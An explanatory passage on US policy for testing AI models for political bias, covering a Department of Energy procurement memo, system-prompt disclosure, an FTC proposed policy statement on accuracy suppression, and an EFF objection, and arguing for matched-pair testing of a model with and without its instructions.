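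The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closer to requiring the procedure described here. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, and systems must undergo tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before use. Afterwards, the department expects periodic reports and notice of significant model updates. It gives prompt-pair analysis and monitoring for drift as examples of independent testing. Each solicitation must set its own minimum thresholds, so how strong the evidence is will depend on the official who writes the solicitation.

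A disclosed system prompt shows what the vendor asked the model to do, but not how the model behaves, because the same sentence can have opposite effects in different models. Disclosure still lets outsiders check the vendor's figures by running the model with and without the prompt. It can also reveal a line that undermines the instruction to be neutral, such as a strict word limit.

In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, says a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its model away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The company could avoid this by truthfully disclosing that it gives priority to other aims, though the law firm Reed Smith says it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly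 and conspicuously. The agency took comments on the proposal until July 31, 2026.

This approach tests whether a company is honest about its aims, not whether its model is impartial. A company could satisfy the proposal by disclosing a partisan aim. Another could sincerely tell its model to be neutral, disclose that instruction, and still sell a system whose answers favour one side. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, compares the proposal to letting online platforms set their own moderation rules if they publish them and apply them consistently. A published prompt can't establish consistency, and checking it would take the same kind of test on many queries.

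The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the proposal treats a model like a measuring instrument that someone can calibrate. It argues that developers can't produce a useful model without making choices, so there is never a purely factual version for later changes to distort. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires an unaltered original for comparison. It is weaker against matched pairs, which compare how a model treats one applicant or viewpoint with how it treats another. To measure an instruction's effect, the tester only needs to compare the same model with and without the instruction.
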